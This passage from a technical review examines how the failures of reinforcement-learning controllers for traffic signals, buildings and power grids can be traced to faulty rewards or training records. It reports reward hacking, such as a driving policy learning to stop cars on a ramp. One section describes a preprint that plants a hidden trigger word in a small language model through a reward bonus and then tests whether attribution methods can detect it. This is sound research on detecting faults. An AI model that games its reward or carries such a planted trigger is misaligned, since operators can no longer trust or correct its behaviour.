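| On average speed, with a penalty for straying from human-like driving | −1.15 |
| On the true reward | −0.93 |
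| Human-like driving, for comparison | −2.28 |

Training on the true reward removed the problem, so the reward was the cause. The penalized policy did better than human-like driving, although its reward still contained the fault. The penalty kept the policy away from situations that human-like driving rarely produces, such as a car stopping indefinitely on a ramp. But the figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and an operator who can't measure the true reward would have trouble choosing among them.

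An audit of old driving data would probably have approved the faulty reward, average speed. *Correlated Proxies* found that average speed and the true reward rise together when cars drive like people. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two, but they measured it on their own policies, some barely trained and some fully trained. A correlation between two rewards holds only for the kind of driving that produced the data.

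Comparing the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy did not help much either. Pan and colleagues built detectors that score how much the two policies differ, then measured how often a problematic policy scored higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. For the average-speed reward, two detectors that averaged the difference over a run reached 53% and 55%, and one that used the range of the difference reached 71%. Commute times would have revealed the fault directly. If people can watch the behavior, their judgments are another source of evidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses people's preferences between behaviors to correct a faulty reward, and reports that this works substantially better on Pan and colleagues' tasks than learning a new reward from preferences alone.

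### Queue length, delay and pressure at traffic lights

Operators of traffic lights mostly want short journeys, but travel time is awkward to use as a reward. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Hierarchically and Cooperatively Learning Traffic Signal Control* that it becomes available long after the signal changes that affected it. Developers therefore use measurements that are available immediately. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) lists several, including queue length, waiting time, change of delay and how often the signal changes.

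Queue length has the best theoretical support. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, show that in a simplified intersection the average travel time is

$$\bar{T} = \frac{\tau\,\bar{q}}{N} + \frac{l}{\mu}$$

where $N$ cars pass through in $\tau$ seconds, $\bar{q}$ is the average number of cars waiting, $l$ is the length of the road and $\mu$ is the speed of a car that doesn't have to stop. Every second that a car waits adds one to the queue for that second, so adding up the queues gives the total waiting time. If 10 cars take 60 seconds to clear and 5 are waiting on average, they wait for 300 seconds in total, or 30 each. The rest of the journey takes the same time whatever the signal does, so the shortest average queue gives the shortest average journey.

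The proof assumes that every car is either waiting or moving freely, that all the cars have left by the end, and that the learner doesn't discount later rewards. It also requires a count of the whole queue. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) notes that induction loops, wire sensors in the road surface, are enough to supply a queue reward. If the loops cover only the last 100 meters of a road, though, the controller gets no penalty for cars waiting further back. This would be the same kind of fault as measuring speed only near the merge.

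Zheng and colleagues trained a controller for one simulated intersection with steady traffic, changing the reward but keeping the inputs the same. In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) ran a similar test in their own simulator, which models traffic as a flow instead of tracking each car. They trained deep Q-networks on four rewards and scored each network on queue length, where a score closer to zero is better.

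| Reward used in training | Average travel time (Zheng and colleagues) | Queue score (Su and Deng) |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 31.66 seconds | −25,099 |
| Delay | 105.57 seconds | −25,099 |
| Number of vehicles | 33.21 seconds | – |
| Pressure | – | −16,762 |
| Throughput | – | −41,435 |

Both tests changed only the reward, so they nearly isolate its effect, but neither paper reports repeated runs for these figures. In another experiment, Su and Deng trained the same kind of learner with a queue-length reward on five seeds, and the standard deviation of the results was about 15% of the average. The gap between pressure and queue length in the table is 33%, so some of it could be chance.

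Using delay in the reward more than tripled travel time in Zheng and colleagues' test, but gave exactly the same score as queue length in Su and Deng's. This may be because the programs compute delay differently. If one program averages delay over lanes, for example, a lane with a single stopped car counts as much as a lane with twenty. An investigator therefore needs the reward code, because a name like "delay" doesn't specify exactly what the controller learned to reduce.

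Throughput worked poorly as a reward because it hardly changed with the controller's actions and so barely rewarded keeping queues short. The intersection had enough capacity for the traffic, so nearly every car got through eventually, however long it waited. Over the whole evaluation, the four controllers let through between 17,938 and 17,943 vehicles.

Pressure compares the number of cars on either side of an intersection. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026), a controller called PressLight introduced pressure as a reward, and MPLight extended the approach to large networks. The reward is usually the sum of the absolute pressures for all movements through the intersection, multiplied by −1.

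Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north onto a road that already holds 10, and 8 are waiting to go east onto an empty road. The pressure in each direction is the absolute difference between the two counts, so the pressures are 2 and 8, for a total of 10. Letting four cars through in either direction shortens the queues by four, so a reward based on queue length is the same for both choices in that step. If the four cars go north, the pressures become 6 and 8, and the total rises to 14. If they go east, the total falls to 2. A controller rewarded for low pressure will therefore hold back cars that would only join another queue.

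The same subtraction can hide congestion. A junction with 30 cars waiting on one side and 30 stuck on the other has a pressure of zero, the same as an empty road. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) adds a term to its pressure measure so that it also reflects the absolute amount of traffic.

Other experiments rank the rewards differently again. *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) gave controllers queue lengths as their input and changed only the reward. A queue-length reward worked slightly better than a pressure reward for the paper's own controller, AttentionLight, and much better for controllers based on CoLight, in which intersections cooperate. *DQN Control Solution for KDD Cup 2021 City Brain Challenge* (2021) found that the pressure reward recommended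 by the competition's organizers did relatively poorly by itself, and that rewards combining delay and queue length did better. The effect of a reward seems to depend on what the controller can observe and how it learns, so an investigator can't assume that a reward is sound because it worked in another controller.

An inaccurate simulator can also hide a weakness in a reward. Su and Deng tested the classic max-pressure rule, which gives the green light to the direction with the highest pressure. The rule is hand-written rather than learned, but it shows what following pressure alone can do. With a minimum green time of five seconds, the average delay was 1.1 seconds in their basic simulator. They then added random arrivals and the two seconds that drivers take to get going. Each signal change now wasted seven seconds, counting the yellow and all-red periods, so a five-second green left only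 42% of the time for moving traffic. The average delay rose to 41 seconds. A version of the rule that weighed the time lost to switching kept the average delay at 1.4 seconds.

On recorded traffic from 12 intersections, Zheng and colleagues' controller had shorter travel times than an earlier one, IntelliLight, at every intersection. IntelliLight used both a more complicated reward and a richer description of the traffic, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the reward.

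### Energy and comfort in buildings

Most building rewards subtract an energy cost and a comfort penalty, each with its own weight. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain that the ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between energy use and comfort. To see how this ratio affects a controller, a developer would retrain it at several ratios and report both energy use and room comfort.

The trade-off between comfort and energy depends on the comfort formula as well as the weight, and formulas differ. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) sets no penalty between 20 °C and 26 °C and one point for each degree outside that range, before weighting and scaling. *Building2Building* (2026), a multi-building benchmark, uses the squared distance from a target temperature. One room 4 degrees too hot receives the same penalty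 as four rooms 1 degree too hot under the linear formula, but four times their combined penalty under the squared one. A controller that lets one room become uncomfortable to save energy may therefore be doing so because of the penalty formula, which changing the weight would not correct.

The units of a reward term also affect how much it counts. If a programmer changes the energy term from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours without changing the weight, energy counts a thousand times as much. *Building2Building* reduces this problem by scaling each term according to the type of building and the performance of a baseline policy, so that the same weight has a similar effect across buildings.

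Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, retrained a controller with four rewards in CityLearn, a simulator for groups of buildings. One soft actor-critic learner controlled five homes with air conditioners and batteries. They ran the training five times for each reward, and each run lasted 50,000 hourly steps, or almost six simulated years. The weights in the table apply to energy use, comfort, and the grid term, which is the paper's name for electricity demand at expensive or high-carbon times. The results are relative to a rule-based controller, which scores 1.

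| Comfort term in the reward | Weights (energy, comfort, grid) | Electricity used | Daily peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.204 | 1.455 |
| Distance from 21 °C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.242 | 1.494 |
| Distance from the setpoint range | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.032 | 0.963 |
| Predicted Mean Vote | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.081 | 1.063 |

Predicted Mean Vote is a standard index that estimates how hot or cold people feel. Zaregarizi and Yavari conclude that rewards without a physical basis can conflict with smooth electricity demand. But the reward based on the setpoint range, which they adjusted by hand, did better than their physics-based reward on all five reported measures. The two worst rewards also gave less weight to the grid term, so the experiment doesn't show whether the comfort term caused their poor results.

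The controller rewarded only for saving energy used 20% more electricity than rule-based control did. If it had learned to maximize its reward, it should have used no more than the other controllers. Training most likely stopped too early, and Zaregarizi and Yavari describe the runs as an early stage of learning. If so, changing the energy weight would not fix the problem.

The results also can't show how energy trades off against comfort. The simulated homes didn't provide indoor air temperature, so the team used outdoor temperature instead. The controller can't affect outdoor temperature, so a comfort term based on it can't favor one action over another. The paper doesn't report whether the homes were comfortable.

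*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) tested a wider range of weights but didn't retrain the policy for each one, because that would have taken too much computing. It trained a policy with a weight of 0.1 on energy, then recalculated that policy's reward at other weights. Like re-ranking a trained controller's estimates, this can show which of two existing controllers scores better at a given weight, but not what a controller would learn to do at that weight.

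Some designs avoid the weight. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller that leaves air quality out of the reward and guarantees ventilation through a separate rule. BCOOLER, the chiller-plant controller, handled comfort similarly. If a room gets too hot under such a controller, the investigator should first check the temperature bound, the sensor and the model that predicts whether an action will violate the bound.

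### Training rewards and competition scores on power grids

In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, the training reward can differ from the official score. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) explains that the organizers ranked controllers by a standard score, while entrants designed their own rewards for training. The score serves as the intended objective, and because it is a written formula, anyone can compare it directly with the reward.

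*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes a score that added up the spare capacity on the lines at every step. If the controller lost the game during a scenario, for example by breaking the grid, its score for that scenario was zero. A training reward that omits this rule can favor the wrong controller. Suppose a scenario lasts three days, or 864 steps. One controller earns 1 point per step but blacks out the grid after 850 steps, while another earns 0.8 per step and finishes. Without the rule, the first controller gets the higher total, 850 points to about 691.

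| Controller | Total without the blackout rule | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 850 | 0 |
| Cautious | 691 | 691 |

This example is invented, and the competition rules show only that such a mismatch was possible. To document a real one, a researcher would have to show that a controller's training reward rose while its official score fell, then retrain it with the missing rule restored. A reward copied from an old entry might also have suited a different score, because the target changed between competitions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers editions from 2019 to 2023, with themes that ranged from feasibility to trust and carbon neutrality.

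Some rewards encourage a controller to do very little. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a reward that gives the controller a bonus for taking no action and penalizes arbitrary changes, because the team prioritized survival time over goals such as economic efficiency. If a controller trained this way missed easy improvements, the bonus for inaction would be an obvious possible cause, which an investigator could test by removing the bonus and retraining.

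Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, provide a common reward for 39 simulated grid tasks, which they developed with grid operators:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The survival term ranges from 0 to 1, the overload term from −1 to 1, and the cost term, which covers energy losses and the expense of changing power plant output, from −1 to 0. With equal weights, the sum of the three can be negative while the grid is still running, so this reward could also favor an early shutdown. An investigator can check for this by adding up the rewards a controller received in difficult periods and comparing the total with what it would have received if the episode had ended.

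In RL2Grid, both the reward and the set of available actions favor keeping the grid running. The team selected the wiring changes the controller can make by ranking them on how long each kept a simulated grid running. If this ranking excluded an action that would have reduced energy losses, no change to the cost weight could make the controller use it. The benchmark also includes optional hand-written rules for idling and for restoring the grid's normal wiring. A controller that does nothing may be following one of these rules, so an investigator has to switch the rule off before attributing the behavior to the reward.

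### Failures in working infrastructure

All of these experiments used simulators, and none of the papers traces a failure in real traffic signals, buildings or power grids to a reward. Field trials do sometimes report unwelcome behavior. The occupants of the house in Indiana complained, for example, but a faulty sensor or a poor model of the house could have led to the same complaints.

Testing the reward in a real building would require two controllers trained identically except for their comfort penalties. The operator could alternate them, as Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER with the plant's rules, and compare complaints and indoor temperatures on days with similar weather. Each controller would have to run for enough days to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weather, so occupants would have to live with the faulty controller for half of the test.

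## How to tell whether an attribution is right

An influence method scores whatever records it receives, so it produces a top ten even if the scores are noise. Those records will often look relevant. Suppose a cooling controller overcools a building on a mild morning, and the method returns a list of mild mornings from the log. A search for similar weather would return much the same list, so the list can seem a reasonable explanation even if those mornings had little influence on the controller.

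An experiment in *CUPID* (2025) shows how a sensible explanation can be wrong. A robot arm learned by imitation to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened to be more common in front of a white background. In tests in front of that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts.

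One method for finding bad demonstrations looks for states that distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. It seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed. *CUPID*'s influence scores instead picked out the horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the team filtered the demonstrations with those scores and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. That figure comes from only 25 attempts, but the retraining is much better evidence than the plausibility of either explanation.

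### Removing the named records

The most direct test is to remove the records identified in the attribution, retrain, and check whether the behavior changes. A change alone is weak evidence, because removing almost any data alters a controller somewhat. The investigator also has to remove random sets of the same size and compare the effects.

The random sets should resemble the named records in other ways too. If the named records are 42 working days in spring, 42 days drawn from the whole year would include weekends and heat waves, and removing those could change the controller for unrelated reasons. Other spring working days make a fairer comparison.

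Suppose removing the named days raises a setpoint by three degrees, and removing each of 19 comparable sets raises it by less. If the named days were no different from the others, they would have the largest of the 20 effects only one time in 20. This reasoning holds only if the investigator chose the days before seeing any results. Someone who tests ten unrelated lists of days has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that ranks first by chance.

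The computing time needed rises quickly when the effects are small. Liu and colleagues retrained 32 times for each of 100 groups of records in their removal test, and repeated the test on three seeds, for a total of 9,600 retrainings per robot. Each retraining covered only two rounds of PPO. At the 19 seconds a round they report for the Ant robot, this would take about four days on one machine. The same test over Ant's full 500 rounds would take almost three years.

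Cheaper checks, such as the sign check that Hiraoka and colleagues used, don't show what removing the records would do to the return.

### How much training runs differ by chance

Retraining gives a different controller even when the data and settings stay the same. Henderson, Islam and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) with trust-region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO. They trained the HalfCheetah robot ten times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were so far apart that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. If someone had removed an episode before the second five runs, the removal would have appeared to have a large effect.

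For PPO on the same robot, Henderson and colleagues report an average return of 3,043, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,920 to 4,165. Removing data could change that average by a quarter without anyone being able to tell. Returns also varied with the software. On HalfCheetah, three published versions of trust-region policy optimization with the same network size had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. An investigator who retrains with a different version may measure the difference between programs instead of the effect of the removed data.

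Fixing the seed doesn't rule out random variation as the cause of a change in behavior. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on software for training controllers in the Gazebo robot simulator, compares repeated runs of a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed had identical parameters at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean. An analyst who used only one seed would see no random variation and might attribute any change after removing a training record to that record. But if the controller gathers its own data, removing any record can make the run diverge from the original much as a new seed would.

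The more results vary between training runs, the more runs an investigator needs. If the return varies by 7%, an investigator needs about eight runs with the suspected records and eight without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 2% change takes almost 200 of each. Comparing how often an unwanted behavior appears also takes many runs. If it appears in six of ten controllers trained with the records and two of ten trained without them, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six.

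Averages can also miss an effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a range of possible outcomes, and ask how the data change that range. They define the influence of an example as

$$\Delta\left(P_{\text{with}},\,P_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the attribution target over training runs, with or without the example, and $\Delta$ is a measure of the difference. It can be the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

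Suppose every controller trained on a full building log chooses a setpoint of 7 °C on a certain morning. When the days after a chiller repair are left out of training, half of the controllers choose 5 °C and the other half 9 °C. Including those days therefore made the controllers agree. Leaving them out raises the variance from 0 to 4, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of setpoints is 2 °C. A comparison of averages would miss this influence, because the average is 7 °C in both cases.

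Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example in a small regression task barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. With images of handwritten digits, they could also predict which examples to remove to make the runs more alike. An operator who retrains a controller every month might value consistency between runs more than a slightly better average.

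They also argue that when influence scores fail to match the results of removing one example, the usual reason is noise in retraining. The scores may still describe the average effect correctly. But an investigator still can't confirm an effect too small to measure. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) had already found that an example's true influence varies with the network's initial parameters and the order of its training batches.

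Both papers study learners with fixed datasets. When a controller gathers its own data, a record can also change what data it collects later. Rege counts that change as part of the record's effect rather than noise, so repeated runs should normally collect the later data again.

### Planting a known cause

Removing the records that a method lists as causes tests only that list. To test the method, a researcher can plant a known cause during training and see whether the method finds it. Nautiyal did this in a single-author preprint, with a test called BehaviorTrace. The preprint studies a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the test checks for several mistakes that are just as easy to make with a controller.

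The planted behavior was to produce the made-up word "QZXBT" in reply to another, "frobnitz". A short supervised warm-up on ten examples introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, the software randomly selected half of the responses and gave a bonus to those that contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the responses that received the bonus as the cause of the behavior.

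Nautiyal had checked that such a cause was real in an earlier, very similar setup, where the bonus continued throughout training. Removing the boosted responses and retraining lowered the share of 20 test prompts for which the model produced the word. The share fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses did not change the share on any seed. On one seed, the model retrained without the boosted responses still produced the word for about 65% of the prompts, which Nautiyal attributes to the warm-up.

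For the main test, Nautiyal ranked the training responses with several standard gradient methods, each aimed at the planted word, and with a control that used only the size of the gradient. Each ranking's score is the share of its top $N$ responses that were boosted, where $N$ is the total number of boosted responses.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the word | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
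| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Highest possible score | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

Gradient size alone scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds, without using any information about the word. A score four times higher than chance therefore isn't enough to show that an attribution is right.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), explains this result. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses. GRPO subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. If all four responses had the same reward, the model learned nothing from them. The planted bonus made the rewards differ, which produced large gradients. The methods had identified the steps at which the model learned something. Among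 the early steps with an update, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The software had saved only one gradient per step, so no method could have distinguished the responses within a step.

Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each response, using new responses from a checkpoint because the logs had not kept the original text. By this stage, 82% to 93% of the responses contained the word, so a response without it was improbable for that model. Ranking responses by probability identified the ones with the word at least as well as any gradient method.

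After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed. The direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance, while its size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. With a new batch of responses from the second model, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526. Someone who ran only one seed or drew only one batch could have reached either conclusion.

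One signal held on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient of the planted word alone, instead of the whole response, and compared its direction with a target built from responses in which the word really occurred. The cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. It was close to zero or negative when the target was built by placing the word at the start of a reply. The result is promising, but it shows only that two gradients point in similar directions, and nobody has yet used it to pick out the boosted responses.

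The preprint ends with a checklist of six controls. Most have a natural counterpart for a controller, given in the right-hand column.

| Nautiyal's check | Counterpart for a controller |
|---|---|
| Beat a ranking by gradient size alone | The same, plus rankings by age and by size of reward |
| Work out the highest possible score first | Check whether several records share one saved gradient |
| Confirm that the gradient covers the relevant parameters | Save the full gradient, which is practical for a small network |
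| Build the target where the behavior really occurs | Use logged states in which the controller misbehaved |
| Beat a ranking by the probability of each response | Rank records by how probable the policy now makes their actions |
| Repeat with several seeds and fresh samples | Retrain with several seeds and test under several sets of weather or demand |

The third check came from a mistake in an early version of the software, which saved only the first 65,536 parameters and so left out all of those for the planted word.

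The need for several seeds most clearly applies to controllers too, because Henderson and colleagues found the same instability in simulated robots. The link between the bonus and gradient size depends on how GRPO scales rewards, and Nautiyal warns that it may differ under PPO. The result for single words suggests scoring single records instead of whole episodes, but only by analogy. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the boosted responses, so the test can't show how well attribution works when the cause looks nothing like the behavior.

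### Planted faults in control tasks

Planted examples are hard to find even in a fixed dataset. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that, for deep neural networks, standard influence functions fail to accurately identify training examples that were deliberately corrupted.

In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on building control. They trained neural-network controllers for six simulated systems, including heating and cooling in a multi-zone building, and added faulty demonstrations to the training data. Their method extends influence functions to account for safety limits and for how early errors spread through the controlled system. A score of 1 means that every faulty demonstration ranks above every sound one, and guessing scores 0.5. In the building, with 10% of the demonstrations faulty, the new method scored 0.92 and standard influence functions scored 0.50.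 At the other three fault rates, the new method scored 0.73.

These averages come from three seeds, and in some cases the results varied widely between seeds. For a simulated drone with 10% faulty demonstrations, the average was 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47. Two perfect scores and a zero would give those figures, so the method may have ranked the faulty demonstrations first on two seeds and last on the third. The controllers learned by imitating an expert, without receiving rewards or gathering their own data, so the test also leaves out two of the main difficulties in tracing a reinforcement-learning controller.

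*TrajDeleter* (2024) planted faults in reinforcement learning by altering the actions in 5% of a fixed dataset. This lowered average returns by 7% to 37% on three tasks, and the paper's method for removing the effect of chosen episodes restored the controllers to about the level of retraining on clean data. But the method was given a list of the altered episodes, so the experiment did not test whether they could be found. Hiraoka and colleagues came closer to testing this with planted rewards, but their method sometimes scored the planted records as helpful.

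No one seems to have published a test of whether an attribution method can find a fault planted in the training of a reinforcement-learning controller for a grid, a building or traffic signals. Such a test would be fairly easy to run in a simulator. A researcher could make a temperature sensor read two degrees low during 20 of 1,000 training episodes, and train several controllers with and without the fault to confirm that it changes their behavior. To pass, the attribution method would have to rank those 20 episodes higher than the simple controls do. Repeating the test with smaller sensor errors would show how large a fault has to be before the method finds it.

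### Causes that no record contains

All of these tests assume that some record caused the behavior. Some failures have causes that ranking the records cannot identify, and each of these causes needs its own test.

| Cause | Why a ranking misses it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | The same data usually produce a sound controller | Retrain on all the data with many seeds |
| A situation missing from training | No record of it exists | Add the situation and retrain |
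| A simulator that differs from the plant | Every record has the same error, so none stands out | Compare simulated and measured results of the same actions |
| A safety layer that overrides actions | The policy did not choose the action | Compare the policy's output with the command that took effect |

A failure can depend on both the seed and the data. If two of 20 controllers trained on the same log with different seeds misbehave, the log alone did not determine the failure, but some of its records may still have raised the chance of failure from zero to one in ten. When a controller gathers its own data, the seed also affects which records exist.

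Attributions are most deceptive when the relevant situation was missing from training, because an attribution can then pass the removal tests and still lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a grid has 20 lines, and the simulator used to train a controller produced the failure of each line separately but none of the 190 possible pairs of failures. A storm disconnects two lines at once, and the controller reroutes power onto a third line, which overloads.

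An influence method applied to the rerouting action will still rank the training records. The highest scores will probably go to episodes in which one of the two lines failed and rerouting onto the third line worked. If the controller stops rerouting power that way after it is retrained without those episodes, and removing random episodes has no such effect, the attribution is correct in a narrow sense, because the controller did learn the action from them. But those episodes were good training data, and without them the controller is likely to handle single failures worse. It will also still have no training on double failures.

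To test whether the missing situation caused the failure, the investigator has to add data. One set of controllers trains with extra episodes in which both lines fail, and another trains with the same number of extra ordinary episodes. If only the first set handles the storm, the gap in training explains the failure. A third set could train with extra episodes in which other pairs of lines fail, which would show whether the controller needs this exact pair or just some experience of losing two lines.

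Influence scores can sometimes help fix a failure even when its cause is missing from the data. In another experiment in *CUPID*, a robot had to move a recycling bin into place by sliding it or picking it up, and two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, and the robot, which always slid it, failed every time. The scores linked these failures to the sliding demonstrations, but they could not have revealed that the bin had changed. After the team filtered the demonstrations using the scores and retrained the robot, it picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. This worked because the data already contained another way to do the task.

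An inaccurate simulator affects the whole log. If simulated chillers can restart immediately but the real ones must wait two hours, every record of a shutdown makes shutdowns look less risky than they are. Removing some of these records doesn't remove the error, because the rest contain it too. The investigator can find the error by running logged actions from the real plant through the simulator and comparing the results with the plant's.

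A safety layer, such as the guards on the Interstate 24 speed limits, can also introduce errors into the training data. If the controller keeps learning and its log pairs the action it proposed with the result of the action the guard substituted, it will learn false consequences from those records. An attribution method could in principle find the faulty records.

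## What training must save, and an order of investigation

An investigator can find records that pair a controller's proposed action with the result of a different action only if the log holds both actions. Other questions about a controller's training also depend on what the developer saved, and most data that was not saved cannot be recovered later.

| What to save | Question that has no answer without it |
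|---|---|
| Every episode, with the policy version that collected it and the probability of each action | What did the controller learn from, and how might a changed learner have acted instead? |
| The records in each training batch, and when each record left the replay buffer | Did the learner ever train on this record, and how often? |
| Checkpoints, with the state of the optimizer | When did the behavior appear, and what would have happened from there without a given record? |
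| Random seeds, library versions and hardware | Does a difference after retraining come from the removed data or from the computer? |
| Simulator version, scenarios and curriculum decisions | What would the learner have experienced if it had collected its data again? |
| Every version of the reward code, with each reward component and the delivered total | Was the formula wrong, or did the wrong number reach the learner? |
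| Raw sensor values, before any cleaning or scaling | Did the reward describe what really happened? |
| The proposed action, the action that took effect, and who or what changed it | Did the policy choose this action at all? |

No method needs the whole list. Removing clusters of episodes requires only the fixed dataset and the training code. Hu and colleagues' scores require the rollout buffer, advantage estimates and parameters from the round being studied, while Liu and colleagues' longer calculation requires the parameters and batch from every update. Hiraoka and colleagues' masks must be part of the network from the start of training.

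Some substitutes for the full data are less useful than they seem. Nautiyal's training logs kept hashes, short fingerprints computed from each response, instead of the text. A hash can confirm that a copy matches the original, but nobody can rebuild the original from it. A checkpoint without the optimizer's state is enough to test behavior but not to resume training exactly. Adam uses running averages of past gradients, so a learner that restarts without them takes different steps from the original run.

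### How much space this takes

A traffic signal that makes a decision every 5 seconds makes about 6.3 million decisions in one simulated year. A record of 0.8 kB can hold 200 four-byte numbers, enough for queue lengths, signal phases, the action and the reward components. The other estimates below assume a network with a million parameters and one update per record, with 256 records in each batch.

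| Saved item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| All records for the year | 5 GB |
| A list of the records in every batch | 6.5 GB |
| 1,000 checkpoints, with Adam's state | 12 GB |
| 100,000 checkpoints, parameters only | 400 GB |
| 100,000 checkpoints, with Adam's state | 1.2 TB |
| One full gradient for every record | 25 TB |

Unless the records include camera images, they take up little storage, so a developer has little reason to discard them. Checkpoints take up most of the space. Saving 100,000 of them means one every 63 updates, and saving 1,000 means one every 6,300. If training is exactly repeatable, 1,000 are enough, because an analyst can recreate any point between two checkpoints by rerunning at most 6,300 updates from the earlier one.

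The gradients don't need to be saved either, since an analyst can compute them later from the records and checkpoints. Nautiyal's software compressed each gradient by adding its entries, with random signs, into 65,536 totals, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. Even compressed this way, the gradients for the traffic signal would take up about 1.7 TB.

The lists of batches take 6.5 GB and are worth saving if the learner uses prioritized replay. With uniform sampling, the state of the random number generator and the order of the records are enough to work out which records the learner drew. With prioritized replay, the draws also depend on the network's predictions, so a tiny difference in a repeated run can change which records the learner draws.

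### Why a saved seed may not repeat the run

A computer rounds the result of every calculation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among many small processors, and unless the software fixes the order, it may combine their results in a different order each time. A seed determines the random numbers but does not affect this order.

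In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), setting three seeds made the random numbers reproducible, but the standard deviation of 100 of them still varied between GPU runs with the same software and platform. The paper attributes this to floating-point arithmetic.

In reinforcement learning, such differences can grow, because a slightly different network eventually takes a different action and then collects different data. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with a deep Q-network that learned the Atari game Breakout. When they gave each source of randomness its own seed and switched on the software's deterministic GPU mode, five runs had identical learning curves. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

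| Source allowed to vary | Standard deviation of final score, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Choice of training batches | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 12.4% |
| Random exploration | 16.9% |
| Random events in the game | 37.7% |
| Initial network parameters | 43.6% |

Rounding differences alone changed the final score noticeably, although they took tens of thousands of steps to produce many different actions. Five runs are too few to rank the sources of variation reliably. When the team compared each run's best score instead of its final one, the choice of batches produced more variation than the GPU did.

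Even deterministic software gave a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU type, operating system and set of library versions. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adds that a library may call other libraries whose random number generators need their own seeds. Developers should therefore record the machine and software as well as the seeds, and save the state of every generator with each checkpoint, because the original seed alone isn't enough to resume a run partway through.

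Nagarajan and colleagues checked that runs were identical by comparing network parameters at intervals. A developer can prepare for the same check by storing a hash of the parameters every few hundred updates. A rerun that fails the check is still evidence, but only as one more training run that differs by chance.

When a controller is trained in a real building, an analyst can't recreate the weather, but can repeat the updates exactly from the logged data if the learner is deterministic.

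### An order of work

No established protocol exists for tracing a controller's behavior. The order proposed here combines the published methods, and nobody seems to have tested it from start to finish on a working plant. It begins with checks that need no training, because any of them may end the investigation.

In an invented example, an office building has a PPO controller that trained for 1,000 rounds in a simulator. Each episode used the weather and occupancy from one recorded day, drawn at random from a pool. The previous controller started cooling the building at 5 a.m. on hot days. Since the operator installed the new one in June, the chillers have stayed off until 7 a.m. on all 14 hot mornings, and the rooms have been too warm when people arrive at 8 a.m.

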